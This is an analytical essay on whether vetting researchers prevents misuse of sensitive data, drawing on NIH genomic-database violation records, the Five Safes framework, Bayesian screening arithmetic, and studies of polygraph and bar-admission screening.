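# Does vetting researchers prevent misuse of sensitive data and AI models?

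## Vetting, misuse and the four kinds of safeguard

Vetting means checking people before giving them something the general public cannot have, in this case sensitive data or a powerful AI model. Statistical offices vet economists who want tax or business records. Health services and genome archives vet medical researchers, and some AI developers vet users before offering them a model withheld from general release. It is hard to establish how much vetting prevents misuse, because it is rarely the only safeguard. The same organisations also limit what approved people can do, keep records of what they did, and penalise some of them afterwards.

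An economist at an American university who wants to work with the US Census Bureau's linked records of employers and employees applies through a website that 16 federal statistical agencies and units share. The application form, which the SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide* (2026) reproduces, covers the research team and their CVs, the research question, the population under study and the reason the project needs confidential data. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, the proposal then goes through at least two subject-matter reviews and several others, which may take twelve weeks. The project must have a statistical purpose, so commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses are not allowed.

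The check on the person begins only after the project is approved. The economist supplies fingerprints and a notarised document, completes online training, fills in a background form covering past addresses, foreign travel, education, jobs and references, and then attends an interview. A US institution must back the application, and the economist must have lived in the US for 36 of the past 60 months. The process takes at least three or four months and ends with a lifelong oath of confidentiality. The economist then works inside a secure facility, without a phone or the internet, and staff review every result before it leaves the room. An economist who breaks the rules can lose the clearance and face legal penalties.

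The economist now has privileged access, meaning access to data or an AI model that the general public lacks. The economist is also a credentialed insider, someone who passed the checks and holds access legitimately. Misuse means using, sharing or handling that access outside its terms, whether carelessly or deliberately. Outside hackers are a separate problem that vetting researchers does not address.

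### What vetting consists of

The economist's application involves five checks, each of which establishes something different. The identity check confirms that the applicant is the person named on the form, and the affiliation check confirms that a university or other body employs or sponsors them. Background checks give a partial record of where someone has lived, worked and travelled, and of what referees think. Training shows, at best, that the applicant has been taught the rules, though it may also change how people behave, which is why statistical agencies put effort into training and managing the researchers they accredit. To check purpose, reviewers can judge whether the proposed study is lawful, feasible and useful, but the proposal is the applicant's own statement of what they intend to do.

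Organisations combine these parts differently, even when they share an application form. The SAP Portal guide lists US citizenship as a condition at the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead requires affiliation with an American educational institution or non-profit body, and the Census Bureau requires affiliation and residence. So "vetted researcher" has no fixed meaning, and evidence about one scheme applies to another only where the checks are similar.

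### The other three safeguards

Technical controls limit what an approved person can see, copy, export or run. Their most developed form is the secure research environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse data without receiving a copy. Shen and Vilhuber describe the usual components in *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data*. Remote desktop software lets a researcher work on a distant machine that the data holder controls. A thin client is a stripped-down terminal for the same purpose. The strictest version shows the screen, accepts mouse and keyboard input, and has no storage. A virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated inside a larger one, can confine each project to its own files.

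Monitoring means logging and reviewing what approved people do with their access. Accountability after the fact means investigating and penalizing misuse once someone has found it.

*Computer Security in the Real World*, by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, similarly divides system defenses into five strategies: isolate, exclude, restrict, recover and punish. Vetting is a form of exclusion, and technical controls are a form of restriction. Punishment depends on auditing, so monitoring and accountability belong together. Isolation keeps everybody out, which would protect the data completely but make the research impossible. Recovery means undoing the damage, and Lampson notes that it does not help with secrecy. A backup can restore a deleted file but cannot make a leaked one confidential again. Protecting sensitive data therefore depends almost entirely on exclusion, restriction and punishment.

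Lampson thinks everyday security depends more on punishment than people suppose, because locks deter only casual intruders and it is the prospect of getting caught that makes crime unattractive. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, add another reason why advance checks are not enough: sometimes nobody can tell beforehand whether a use is legitimate. For example, a doctor treating an emergency patient may need records that belong to another practice. They suggest a system that would let the doctor in after he or she provides a medical ID and a short explanation, log both, and audit the log later. Some wrongful access will already have happened by the time anybody checks the log.

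### The Five Safes

Data holders commonly combine safeguards using a framework called the Five Safes. It began at the UK Office for National Statistics in 2003 as a way to describe a new research facility. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces its spread to statistical offices in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway, and into British and Australian law. Its five questions correspond roughly to the safeguards above, as follows.

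| Dimension | Question | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Vetting of purpose |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data appropriately? | Vetting of identity, affiliation, background and training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Technical controls and monitoring |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal who someone is? | Technical controls, such as removing names |
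| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal it? | Technical controls, through review of results |

The word "safe" misleads people. In *Five Safes*, the most widely cited account, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton insist that safety is a measure and not a state, so each dimension is a scale on which a data holder picks a point. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three versions of one dataset. A version open to anyone on the internet has no controls on people, projects or settings, so it needs full anonymisation. A version for download under licence has some control over users and leaves out details such as precise geography. In a secure facility, where people, projects, settings and outputs are all strictly controlled, the data holder may remove little more than direct identifiers. On this view, vetting helps a data holder offer more detailed records, because the detail it can offer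 depends on how far it can rely on the users and the setting.

The Five Safes framework has no separate dimension for penalties. Desai and colleagues cover them under "safe people", as one of the incentives that affect users. The Australian Computer Society proposed adding a dimension, "safe response", for dealing with breaches. Green and Ritchie doubt that it needs separate treatment, because planning for people and systems normally includes a breach policy, but they concede that a separate heading might force organisations to address breaches.

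The dimensions also depend on one another, which makes the effect of vetting hard to measure. In a simple trade-off, safe use would be a function of two independent quantities, *f*(people, setting), and a data holder could give up some of one for more of the other. Green and Ritchie argue that the true form is closer to *f*(people | setting, setting | people), where the bar means "given". How likely a person is to make a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system works depends on what the person has learned about it. If a facility that applies every control records little misuse, we can't tell from that record alone how much the background check contributed.

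### Kinds of misuse

Which safeguard matters most depends on the kind of misuse. Most misuse falls into five kinds, although a single episode can belong to more than one.

Carelessness includes losing a laptop, saving a file to the wrong drive, and publishing a table in which one cell describes a single recognisable firm. Desai and colleagues state that the great majority of errors by academic users are unintentional. Interviews and police records do little to prevent them, because there is no bad intention to discover. Training can help, but technical controls can do more, since a researcher who never holds a copy of the data cannot lose one, and a reviewer may catch the table before publication.

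A researcher with permission to study wages goes beyond the approved purpose if they use the same records to study divorce. Vetting the purpose establishes what the researcher may do but does not stop them from doing something else. Limiting access to the files a project needs can prevent some of this misuse. When both studies would use the same files, someone has to compare the work done with the work approved. The U.S. Census Bureau does this when it reviews results, by requiring researchers to explain how each output fits the scope of their proposal.

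Vetting addresses deception in applications more directly than any other misuse. Applicants may lie about their name, employer or purpose. Documents can expose a false name, and a call to the institution can expose a false employer. A false purpose is harder to detect because only the applicant fully knows what they intend. If the lie succeeds, technical controls still limit what the applicant can take away.

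In onward sharing, an approved person passes data or access to someone who was not approved, such as a student, a co-author or a client. However thoroughly the approved person was vetted, the recipient was not. Blocking copies and exports stops people from passing on files, but not from lending a colleague a password or letting them read over a shoulder. For those, the organisation has to rely on login monitoring and penalties. Desai and colleagues observe that users who cannot do the analysis become frustrated and have more reason to share their access with others.

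Theft and espionage involve taking data for money, or on behalf of a company or a foreign state. Background investigations are easiest to justify here, because past employment and foreign travel may reveal a tie the applicant would rather hide. Technical controls reduce how much data a thief can take, and monitoring may show an unusual volume of work. Penalties are less of a deterrent to someone who plans to leave the country.

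### Three ways vetting might work

When organisations defend vetting they tend to run together three mechanisms which make quite different demands on the evidence.

The most obvious is selection, in which checks identify bad risks and the organisation refuses them. This works only if the checks predict conduct. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the classic objection in *IDs and the Illusion of Security*, an essay about airport screening. Guards would like to check people's intentions, but no card reveals those, so they check identity instead. They then miss wrongdoers who look ordinary and suspect honest people who don't. Because wrongdoers are rare, Schneier adds, nearly everyone who fits the profile will be a false alarm. An agency that spends months on each applicant learns much more than a brief check on an airline passenger reveals, but whether the extra information helps predict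 what the applicant will do is an empirical question.

Deterrence is a different mechanism, in which people may behave well because others know who they are and can see what they do. Fear of punishment is one reason, but apparently not the only one. The appendix to *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015), a study of university records staff, distinguishes the threat of sanctions from accountability in a psychological sense, which comes from having one's actions linked to one's name, having someone assess them, and having to give reasons. It cites earlier research in which merely expecting to give an account restrained people without any sanction. The same researchers' earlier experiment, *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (2013), found that identifiability, awareness of logging, awareness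 of audits and a sense of others' presence on the system substantially reduced people's intention to break access rules. Both studies used scenarios, such as a clerk who hands a woman her husband's transcript, and asked participants how likely they were to do the same. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, so the results make deterrence plausible but don't show how large the effect is.

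Traceability lets an organisation act after a violation. With a verified name, it can find the person responsible, tell their employer, refuse their next application and, in a serious case, go to the police. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that punishment does not always require identification. They define someone as accountable under a policy if every violation carries some chance of punishment, and a data holder can punish an anonymous user by closing the account. A verified name adds penalties that follow the person outside the system and makes it harder for them to return under another account.

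Only selection needs checks that predict conduct. Deterrence and traceability need the person's real name, some chance that misuse will be discovered, and a person who has something to lose. If background investigations turned out to predict nothing, the argument for selection would fail, but organisations would have the same reasons as before to verify identity. An organisation that relied only on deterrence and traceability could arguably stop checking references and travel history with little loss of protection.

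The argument for selection has four premises:

1. People who would misuse access differ from other applicants at the time they apply.
2. The checks detect that difference.
3. People whom the organisation refuses cannot get access another way.
4. People whom the organisation admits stay as they were when it checked them.

If all four premises hold, refusing the people the checks flag will reduce misuse. But each can hold only in part, and the shortfalls compound. As an invented example, suppose that half of all misuse comes from people who already differed when they applied, and the other half from people who were careless or who changed later. Suppose also that the checks flag half of the people who differed, and that half of those refused find another way in. Selection then prevents one eighth of the misuse, even though no single premise has failed badly.

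The claim that misusers differ from other applicants at the outset is most plausible for spies and fraudsters and least plausible for the careless. Even where a difference exists, checks may miss it because it may not appear in the records that are checked. Desai and colleagues know of no hard evidence that job title, a long list of publications or membership of a professional body marks out a trustworthy researcher, though data holders use all three as signs. Refusal may not keep people out if they can turn to a colleague with access, a second institution with a looser procedure, or a rival dataset or model that will serve as well. The assumption that admitted people stay the same grows weaker with time, because a background check describes an applicant as of one date, and debts, grievances, new employers and offers of money can all arrive later.

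## What recorded violation rates show

If vetting works, approved people should rarely break the rules, and data holders can check this against their own records. The usual measure is the recorded violation rate, the number of known violations divided by the number of approvals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes unusually full figures for its human genetic databases.

The longest series of figures comes from the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), where NIH keeps genetic and health records from past studies, with codes in place of names. Researchers who want records on individuals must apply to an NIH data access committee, and their institution must also sign the application. According to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, the committees had approved 42,292 requests by 1 July 2018, and NIH had identified 38 violations,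 or about one for every 1,100 approvals (0.09%).

### The 38 cases

Approved users committed fewer than half of these violations. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each case in a few lines. The following counts group the cases by who made the mistake.

| Who made the mistake | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users | 17 | Research outside the approved request; data passed to unapproved people; results published too early |
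| NIH staff, committees or software | 12 | Requests approved in error; datasets with the wrong restrictions attached |
| Researchers who submitted data | 8 | Records from people who had not agreed to broad sharing |
| A user's institution | 1 | A weakness in computer security, fixed before any breach |

The categories in the table above are not perfectly distinct. In one case, a researcher uploaded human DNA sequences to an open database because an NIH software filter was switched off. The table counts this case under submitters, though NIH could also be blamed.

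Of the 17 user cases, four were breaches of an embargo, the period in which only the team that collected the data may publish on it. NIH notes that these did not affect the protection of participants. The other 13 amount to about one for every 3,250 approvals. In seven of them, the user did research outside the approved request, and in two of those seven the research also conflicted with restrictions on the dataset. Four users put data where they should not have. One put it on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. Another put it on a commercial cloud service, a third put it on a public website, and the fourth gave it to the editorial office of a journal that had asked for it during peer review. Of the remaining two users, one emailed unencrypted files to other approved users, and the other changed institutions and downloaded data again without a new application.

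Five of NIH's own 12 errors were vetting failures. Committees twice approved requests by mistake, once overlooked whether a user could identify participants, and once approved an application that did not name the required IT director. In the fifth case, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In the other seven, NIH gave properly approved people the wrong files or attached the wrong restrictions. The submitters' errors had even less to do with vetting. In one, 64 approved users downloaded a dataset with no reason to suspect that it included 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing.

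No entry describes theft, a false identity or an attempt to identify a participant. That fits the view of Desai and colleagues that most errors by academic users are unintentional, but it does not confirm it, because the entries rarely record intent, such as whether a researcher went beyond the approved request through inattention or planned to from the start.

### Later counts and why they do not match

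The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, obtained figures for July 2018 to May 2024. Its report *Human Genomic Data* (2025) lists 40 confirmed violations in that period, 36 of which involved restricted data.

| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| No citation of the NIH database in a publication | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
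| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research that broke limits on secondary use | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| Data submitted with identifying details | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

GAO did not regard a missing citation as a data management or security violation and included the ten only for completeness. Excluding them leaves 30 cases. As in the earlier period, some were not the fault of approved users. The "other" cases, for example, include some in which NIH systems gave access to unapproved people.

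A third figure comes from a New York Times article, *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), which counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which NIH released genomic data improperly, researchers used it for unapproved purposes, or it was open to theft. McIntire does not explain how he reached 63, but subtracting the five embargo cases from the 38 and the ten missing citations from the 40 leaves 33 and 30, which add up to 63. In the same article, NIH said it had approved more than 92,000 requests since 2007. Dividing 63 by 92,000 gives 0.07%, which is not an update of the earlier 0.09%, although it looks like one.

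The violation counts cover different things. The 38 violations come from dbGaP alone and include embargo breaches. GAO's 40 come from a wider group of repositories, a few of them open to the public, and include missing citations. If the 63 does combine the two lists, it ends in May 2024, while NIH's 92,000 approvals run to the beginning of 2026. The rate would then include the most recent approvals but no violations committed under them.

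The sources differ more seriously on the denominator, the number of approved requests. NIH's two totals together imply about 50,000 approvals between July 2018 and January 2026, or fewer than 7,000 a year. Yet GAO reports about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 alone, with an approval rate of around 78%, or nearly 37,000 approvals. ASHG (2023), the American Society of Human Genetics, puts the number of approved requests at over 400,000 in five years. These sources cannot all be counting the same thing. One project may ask for several datasets, and researchers have to reapply every year, so the total depends on whether each dataset and each renewal counts as a separate request, and on which repositories are included. The method of counting changes the violation rate even if researchers' behavior is the same. Thirty violations among 50,000 approvals is a rate of 0.06%, while thirty among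 400,000 is less than 0.01%.

None of these denominators is a number of people, either. One approval covers a lead researcher and the staff and trainees they supervise, and one researcher may hold many approvals. The rates also don't account for how long researchers had been approved. Someone whom NIH approved in June 2018 had about a month to break a rule before the count of 38 closed.

*A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* covers the committee that handled six early genetic studies in dbGaP. Through 2011, the committee approved 749 of 945 project requests and recorded eight incidents, or about 1.1 per 100 approved projects. That rate is about twelve times NIH's headline figure. Counting projects instead of datasets may explain part of the gap. The committee also defined incidents broadly, including any departure from the conditions of use, which may explain some more.

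### How violations came to light

All of these rates count only violations that were detected. According to GAO, NIH learned of the 40 later violations from its committees' reviews of annual renewal requests and final reports, from researchers who reported themselves, or from a whistleblower. The committees check whether a project stayed within its approved purpose, whether publications cite the database, and whether anyone without approval took part. These checks depend on what researchers choose to write down. If a researcher ran an extra analysis, learned something from it and never published it, the committee would have no record of it to review.

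Researchers and their institutions promise to notify NIH within 24 hours of identifying a violation, and NIH often imposes no penalty on those who report themselves and quickly fix the problem. NIH records that users reported themselves in three of the 17 user cases before July 2018, one involving research outside the approved request and two involving data uploaded to an outside service. NIH does not explain how it learned of most of the others. It learned of one embargo breach because a trainee who had already submitted a conference abstract asked how to acknowledge the dataset, and it might otherwise have missed the breach.

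GAO found that NIH examined approved users' security measures, such as data encryption and limits on physical access to servers, only after it had reason to suspect an incident. NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because of the volume of research. GAO acknowledged NIH's limited resources but thought it could make more use of the renewal requests and progress reports it already collected. GAO concluded that NIH "may be missing violations that go unreported by researchers". All of Us, a separate NIH programme that keeps the data on its own platform, does conduct random audits.

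The watchdog for NIH's parent department had reported a similar gap six years earlier. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019) found that NIH did not verify whether foreign researchers had completed security training, or whether their institutions had a security plan. NIH agreed to require both but did not agree to add controls to confirm that researchers had complied. A foreign researcher who skipped the training would therefore have been unlikely to appear in the violation figures unless something else went wrong.

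This probably affects which kinds of violations are recorded, as well as how many. Missing citations are the largest category in GAO's list, and anybody can find one by reading the paper. NIH's own errors happen on its own systems, where staff can inspect the files, and an internal audit found one of the 12. But dbGaP lets approved users download data to their own institutions, where NIH mostly cannot see what they do with it.

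### Correcting for what nobody found

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *d* be the fraction of violations that somebody detects. Then

true rate = recorded rate ÷ *d*

If NIH detects half of all violations, the true rate is twice the recorded one. The table applies this adjustment to the 42,292 approvals up to July 2018, first counting all 38 violations and then only the 17 that approved users committed.

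| Fraction detected (*d*) | All violations | Acts of approved users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (NIH finds everything) | 38 (0.09%) | 17 (0.04%) |
| 0.5 | 76 (0.18%) | 34 (0.08%) |
| 0.1 | 380 (0.9%) | 170 (0.4%) |
| 0.01 | 3,800 (9%) | 1,700 (4%) |

The bottom row is included because it is compatible with the recorded figures, not as a forecast. The published rate would be the same if one approval in 1,100 led to a violation and NIH caught them all, or if one in 11 did and NIH caught one violation in a hundred. Without systematic audits, NIH has no good way to tell where the true rate falls between these two.

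The calculation also assumes that *d* is the same for every kind of violation, which is unlikely. Suppose that NIH found all of its own errors, all of the submitters' errors and the one institutional weakness, but only a tenth of users' violations. Users would then account for 170 of the true total of 191, or 89% rather than the recorded 45%. Most recorded violations were not the fault of approved users, but this does not show that users are the smaller problem, because their violations may be detected less often.

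NIH could narrow the range without an enormous effort. If it thoroughly examined 300 approved projects chosen at random and found no violations, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of projects had one. That would rule out the worst row of the table for violations the examination could detect. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 projects with no violations, which may be more than NIH could examine, but examining 300 would still be more informative than another decade of self-reports.

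### Whether serious harm would have surfaced

Defenders of the system can accept that minor violations go unrecorded and still find the record reassuring. When the Inspector General criticised its controls, NIH replied that the concerns about its restricted genomic data were "not supported by evidence", and that the system had so far protected against the risks NIH had identified. It added that policies designed to counter every theoretical risk would halt research. It is sensible to think that serious misuse would come to light. An unencrypted hard drive may go unnoticed for years, but if somebody identified a participant from their DNA or offered a dataset for sale, one would expect a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. None of the 38 cases involved misuse of that kind. The committee for the six early studies recorded eight incidents, most of them procedural, and *A Mechanism for Controlled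 Access to GWAS Data* reports that none violated participants' confidentiality.

How much a lack of recorded cases tells us depends on how likely serious misuse is to be discovered. If each case had a 90% chance of being discovered, the probability that two would both stay hidden would be only 1%, so a decade without a recorded case would be strong evidence that very little had happened. If each had only a 10% chance, ten cases would all stay hidden about 35% of the time, and the same record would be much weaker evidence.

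Misuse is easier to notice when it leads to a publication. Bryan Pesta, a professor, obtained children's brain-study data for one stated purpose and used it to write about race and intelligence. He published in August 2019, and NIH ordered him to stop work the next month. But many serious misuses don't require publication. A company could use data reserved for non-profit research to guide its product development, or a foreign intelligence service could keep a copy. The participants would have no way of knowing, since the files use codes instead of names and nobody tells them who has downloaded their records.

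At least one case of the quieter sort is known. McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained data from a study of American children by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH discovered the fraud and told the study's co-director, which is some evidence that NIH catches such cases. But the public appears to have learned of it only from McIntire's article in January 2026. NIH officials had told GAO that none of the 40 violations up to May 2024 involved China or the other countries the US government treats as adversaries in this field. That may be consistent with McIntire's account, because the fraud may have happened after May. Outsiders who took the lack of news as proof that no such fraud had happened would have been wrong for a year or more.

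The defenders' argument therefore works well for harms that participants or other scientists would notice, but poorly for espionage and commercial theft, which background investigations are supposed to prevent.

### The missing comparison group

Even if the true violation rate is as low as the recorded one, vetting may not be the reason. Most applicants for genomic data are scientists who have a use for it and could lose their careers by misusing it, and few have anything to gain from breaking the rules. They might have behaved just as well if NIH had given them access without any checks. Measuring the effect of the checks requires knowing how people behave without them.

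The violation rate among approved applicants does not show how many violations vetting prevented. Suppose 10,000 people apply to NIH and it approves 78% of them, which is roughly its actual approval rate for requests. Of the 7,800 approved, 0.1% commit a violation, or about eight people. If the 2,200 refused applicants would also have broken the rules at a rate of 0.1%, refusing them prevented only about two violations, but if their rate would have been 5%, it prevented 110. NIH would record the same 0.1% violation rate in both cases, because the refused applicants never had access.

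A low violation rate supports selection only if refused applicants would have behaved worse than approved ones when given the same data under the same scrutiny. There is little reason to expect a large difference at NIH, because its committees do not try to judge character. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that they approved anyone who met the research requirements and agreed to the terms. They refused people whose requests were inconsistent, such as an applicant who asked for radiology data for research unrelated to radiology, and people whose plans went beyond a dataset's restrictions. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* adds that committees may query a proposal whose intent is unclear or which might stigmatise a group, and can return a request for revision. Some of the people NIH refuses are presumably honest researchers who filled in the form badly, and some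 of them reapply. Following them up would test whether NIH's review of purpose helps, but not whether checking fingerprints, references or travel histories would, because those checks play no part in NIH's decisions.

NIH's low rate of recorded violations is thus weak evidence for the U.S. Census Bureau's heavier vetting. If anything, it suggests that NIH's much lighter checks are enough, but that evidence is also weak because violations can go undetected.

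The closest thing to a comparison group is applicants from China, Russia and four other countries of concern. Until April 2024, NIH committees treated their requests like any others and approved them at a similar rate. NIH then told the committees to reject all new requests from these countries, partly because a few had raised doubts about who was really applying. GAO reports that these countries accounted for about 7% of requests in fiscal year 2023, so if their researchers had committed violations at the average rate, two or three of the 40 recorded cases would have been theirs. None were. This doesn't support the ban, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because with so few cases the result could easily be chance, and self-reports and whistleblower reports may well be less likely to reach NIH from abroad.

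Studying refused applicants could only test whether vetting screens out people who would misuse data. Vetting might also work by deterrence, because people behave better when an organisation knows their names. Testing that would require comparing similar researchers with and without verified identities. The unvetted group might come from repositories that ask only for registration, which a draft policy from NIH (2025) would not class as controlled-access. But these repositories probably hold less sensitive data, and somebody would have to look for violations equally hard in both groups. A data holder could get a clearer answer by admitting a random selection of borderline applicants and auditing everyone in the same way.

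NIH's recent reforms will improve detection but won't show whether vetting prevents misuse. In September 2025, NIH ordered its restricted repositories to log and audit use and to verify the identities of researchers and institutions, with full effect from 25 February 2026. GAO now considers its recommendation on monitoring implemented. Because identity checks and monitoring became stricter at the same time, nobody will be able to tell which one caused any fall in misuse. The recorded violation rate may well rise at first, because NIH will find violations it used to miss.

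## How well screening can predict rare misconduct

NIH's records cannot show how the applicants it refused would have behaved. But the argument for selection also assumes that checks can distinguish people who would misuse access from those who would not, and researchers have tested that assumption in other settings. They compared lie-detector charts, criminal records, credit reports and questionnaires with people's later behavior. Their subjects were mostly employees, soldiers and lawyers, not researchers who wanted data, so the results apply only partly here.

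### The arithmetic of rare events

Three numbers determine what a check can do. Its sensitivity is the share of would-be misusers it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest applicants it flags. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would misuse access. Bayes' theorem, a standard rule of probability, combines them:

chance that a flagged person is a real risk = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

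Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them would misuse it. A check with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate flags eight of the ten and misses two. It also flags 999 of the 9,990 honest applicants. Fewer than 1% of the 1,007 people flagged would misuse their access.

The check is still informative. An applicant's chance of being a misuser is one in 1,000 before the check, about one in 126 after being flagged, and about one in 4,500 after passing. But honest applicants outnumber misusers by 999 to one, so even a small false-positive rate can flag more honest people than misusers. That rate would have to fall below about 0.08%, or eight of the 9,990 honest applicants, before a flagged person was more likely to be a misuser than not.

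An identity check misses misusers who apply under their own names. Suppose nine of the ten misusers are employed researchers who do this, and the tenth is an impostor. A check that always exposes impostors then has a sensitivity of only 10%. If it also flags 1% of honest applicants, perhaps because two documents spell a name differently, it flags about 100 honest people along with the impostor. About 1% of those flagged are real risks, slightly more than in the first example, but the check stops one misuser instead of eight.

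### The polygraph study

The National Research Council committee report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence on how well polygraph tests work for security screening, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Some US agencies use these tests on their own staff. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying.

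It found 57 studies good enough to use. Fifty were laboratory studies, covering 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The other seven used 582 tests from the files of police forces and polygraph examiners, where a confession or other strong evidence indicated who had lied. All 57 concerned specific incidents, typically a mock crime, and only four followed the incident with the general questions used in screening.

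The National Research Council committee measured accuracy with an index, *A*, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect test. It can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar gives a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory datasets and 0.89 in the field ones. But among studies with a false-positive rate of roughly 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%.

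The committee thought these figures overstated the test's accuracy in real investigations, and overstated it even more in screening. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose if the examiner disbelieves them. In the field, examiners often know the evidence against a suspect before they start, which can make the test look more accurate than it is. Screening questions are also vague. Someone asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know the truthful answer. When screening job applicants, the examiner must also use past conduct, such as drug use, to predict something quite different, such as spying. The committee found one field study that bore directly on the accuracy of such screening, and it was flawed.

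The committee generously assumed an *A* of 0.90 and imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Examiners could cut that number to 39 by requiring stronger signs of deception, but then eight of the ten spies would pass.

An appendix, National Academies Press' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, extends the calculation to other conditions. These are some of its values for the number of innocent people flagged per guilty person caught:

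| Base rate | *A* = 0.90, 80% caught | *A* = 0.90, 20% caught | *A* = 0.70, 80% caught | *A* = 0.70, 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 2.0 | 63 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 20 | 634 | 240 |

The base rate has by far the largest effect on the number of innocent people flagged per guilty person. At 80% sensitivity, reducing *A* from 0.90 to 0.70 roughly triples that number, while reducing the base rate from one in two to one in 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,000. The same test can therefore be useful to detectives with a few suspects but nearly useless for screening a workforce. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

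It did suggest that polygraph screening might deter violations and prompt admissions. Those benefits depend on employees believing that the test works, whether or not it does. But if managers believe it too, they may relax other precautions.

### What carries over to other checks

The arithmetic applies to any check. The National Research Council makes this point about alternatives with accuracy similar to the polygraph's, none of which had yet outperformed the polygraph. The council's accuracy estimates are based on bodily responses to questions, so they don't apply to a reviewer who reads court records or calls a former employer, whose evidence could be better or worse.

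The base rate also depends on the type of misuse. The committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. It assumed that many more people disclose classified information in small ways, such as by telling a spouse. Researchers probably also use data for unapproved studies far more often than for espionage. NIH's recorded violation rate does not establish how often either happens.

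Some checks establish a fact without predicting behaviour. If a university says it has never employed an applicant who claims to work there, the organisation vetting them has good grounds to refuse access, however rare impostors are. A phone call can also clear most honest applicants whose documents do not match. A check that finds old debts, however, cannot establish that the applicant will sell data years later.

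Doctors often deal with false positives by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The committee noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several security checks but found no serious studies of doing so. In the worked example, a second check with the same error rates would leave about six misusers and 100 honest people flagged, if its errors were unrelated to the first check's. That condition is hard to meet when both checks examine a person's past, because someone with a clean history will pass both.

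### Criminal records, debts and later misconduct

The closest parallel to vetting researchers may be US states' vetting of lawyers. Before admitting applicants, states ask about convictions, debts, past jobs and mental health. Connecticut refuses only one or two people a year on these grounds, about 0.14% of applicants. A study there can therefore include people whom a stricter system would have turned away, a group missing from NIH's figures. Some people with bad records may never have applied, however.

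In *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (2014), the law professor Leslie Levin describes a study she did with two collaborators. They took all 152 lawyers who were admitted from 1989 through 1992 and disciplined by 2009, and compared their application files with those of a random sample of colleagues with clean records. About 2.4% of all lawyers admitted in those years had been disciplined. The complaint that led to discipline came an average of 10.7 years after admission.

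The lawyers who were later disciplined did look different at the outset. The first two columns of figures below are Levin's, and the last two apply them to 10,000 applicants, of whom 240 would later face discipline.

| Information in the file | Later disciplined | Never disciplined | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquent credit account | 23.8% | 7.2% | 57 | 703 |
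| Suspended driving licence | 13.1% | 5.4% | 31 | 527 |
| Criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% | 13 | 205 |

Delinquent credit was the best of the three predictors, but more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would never face discipline. After adjustment for other factors, delinquent credit raised the chance of discipline by about 2.7 percentage points. A conviction raised it by 1.1 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Being male, which nobody proposes as a reason to bar someone from practicing law, raised it by 2.5 points, almost as much as delinquent credit.

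The researchers then combined everything in the files into a statistical model, which correctly identified two of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find. This result slightly understates the files' predictive value, because the model predicted discipline only when it estimated the chance at above 50%. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the disciplined lawyers but also flagged more innocent ones. Levin also notes that Connecticut mostly relied on applicants to report their own convictions, and that the authorities miss a good deal of misconduct. Better records might therefore improve the predictions.

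The evidence that screening can predict serious misuse is even weaker. The full account of the study, *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), reports that several predictors were more strongly associated with minor discipline than with severe discipline. It suggests that career paths partly explain the association. Applicants with debts may come from poorer families, attend less prestigious law schools and end up practising alone, where nobody else answers the phone and clients complain of neglect. Bad credit would then be more a sign of lacking office support than of dishonesty.

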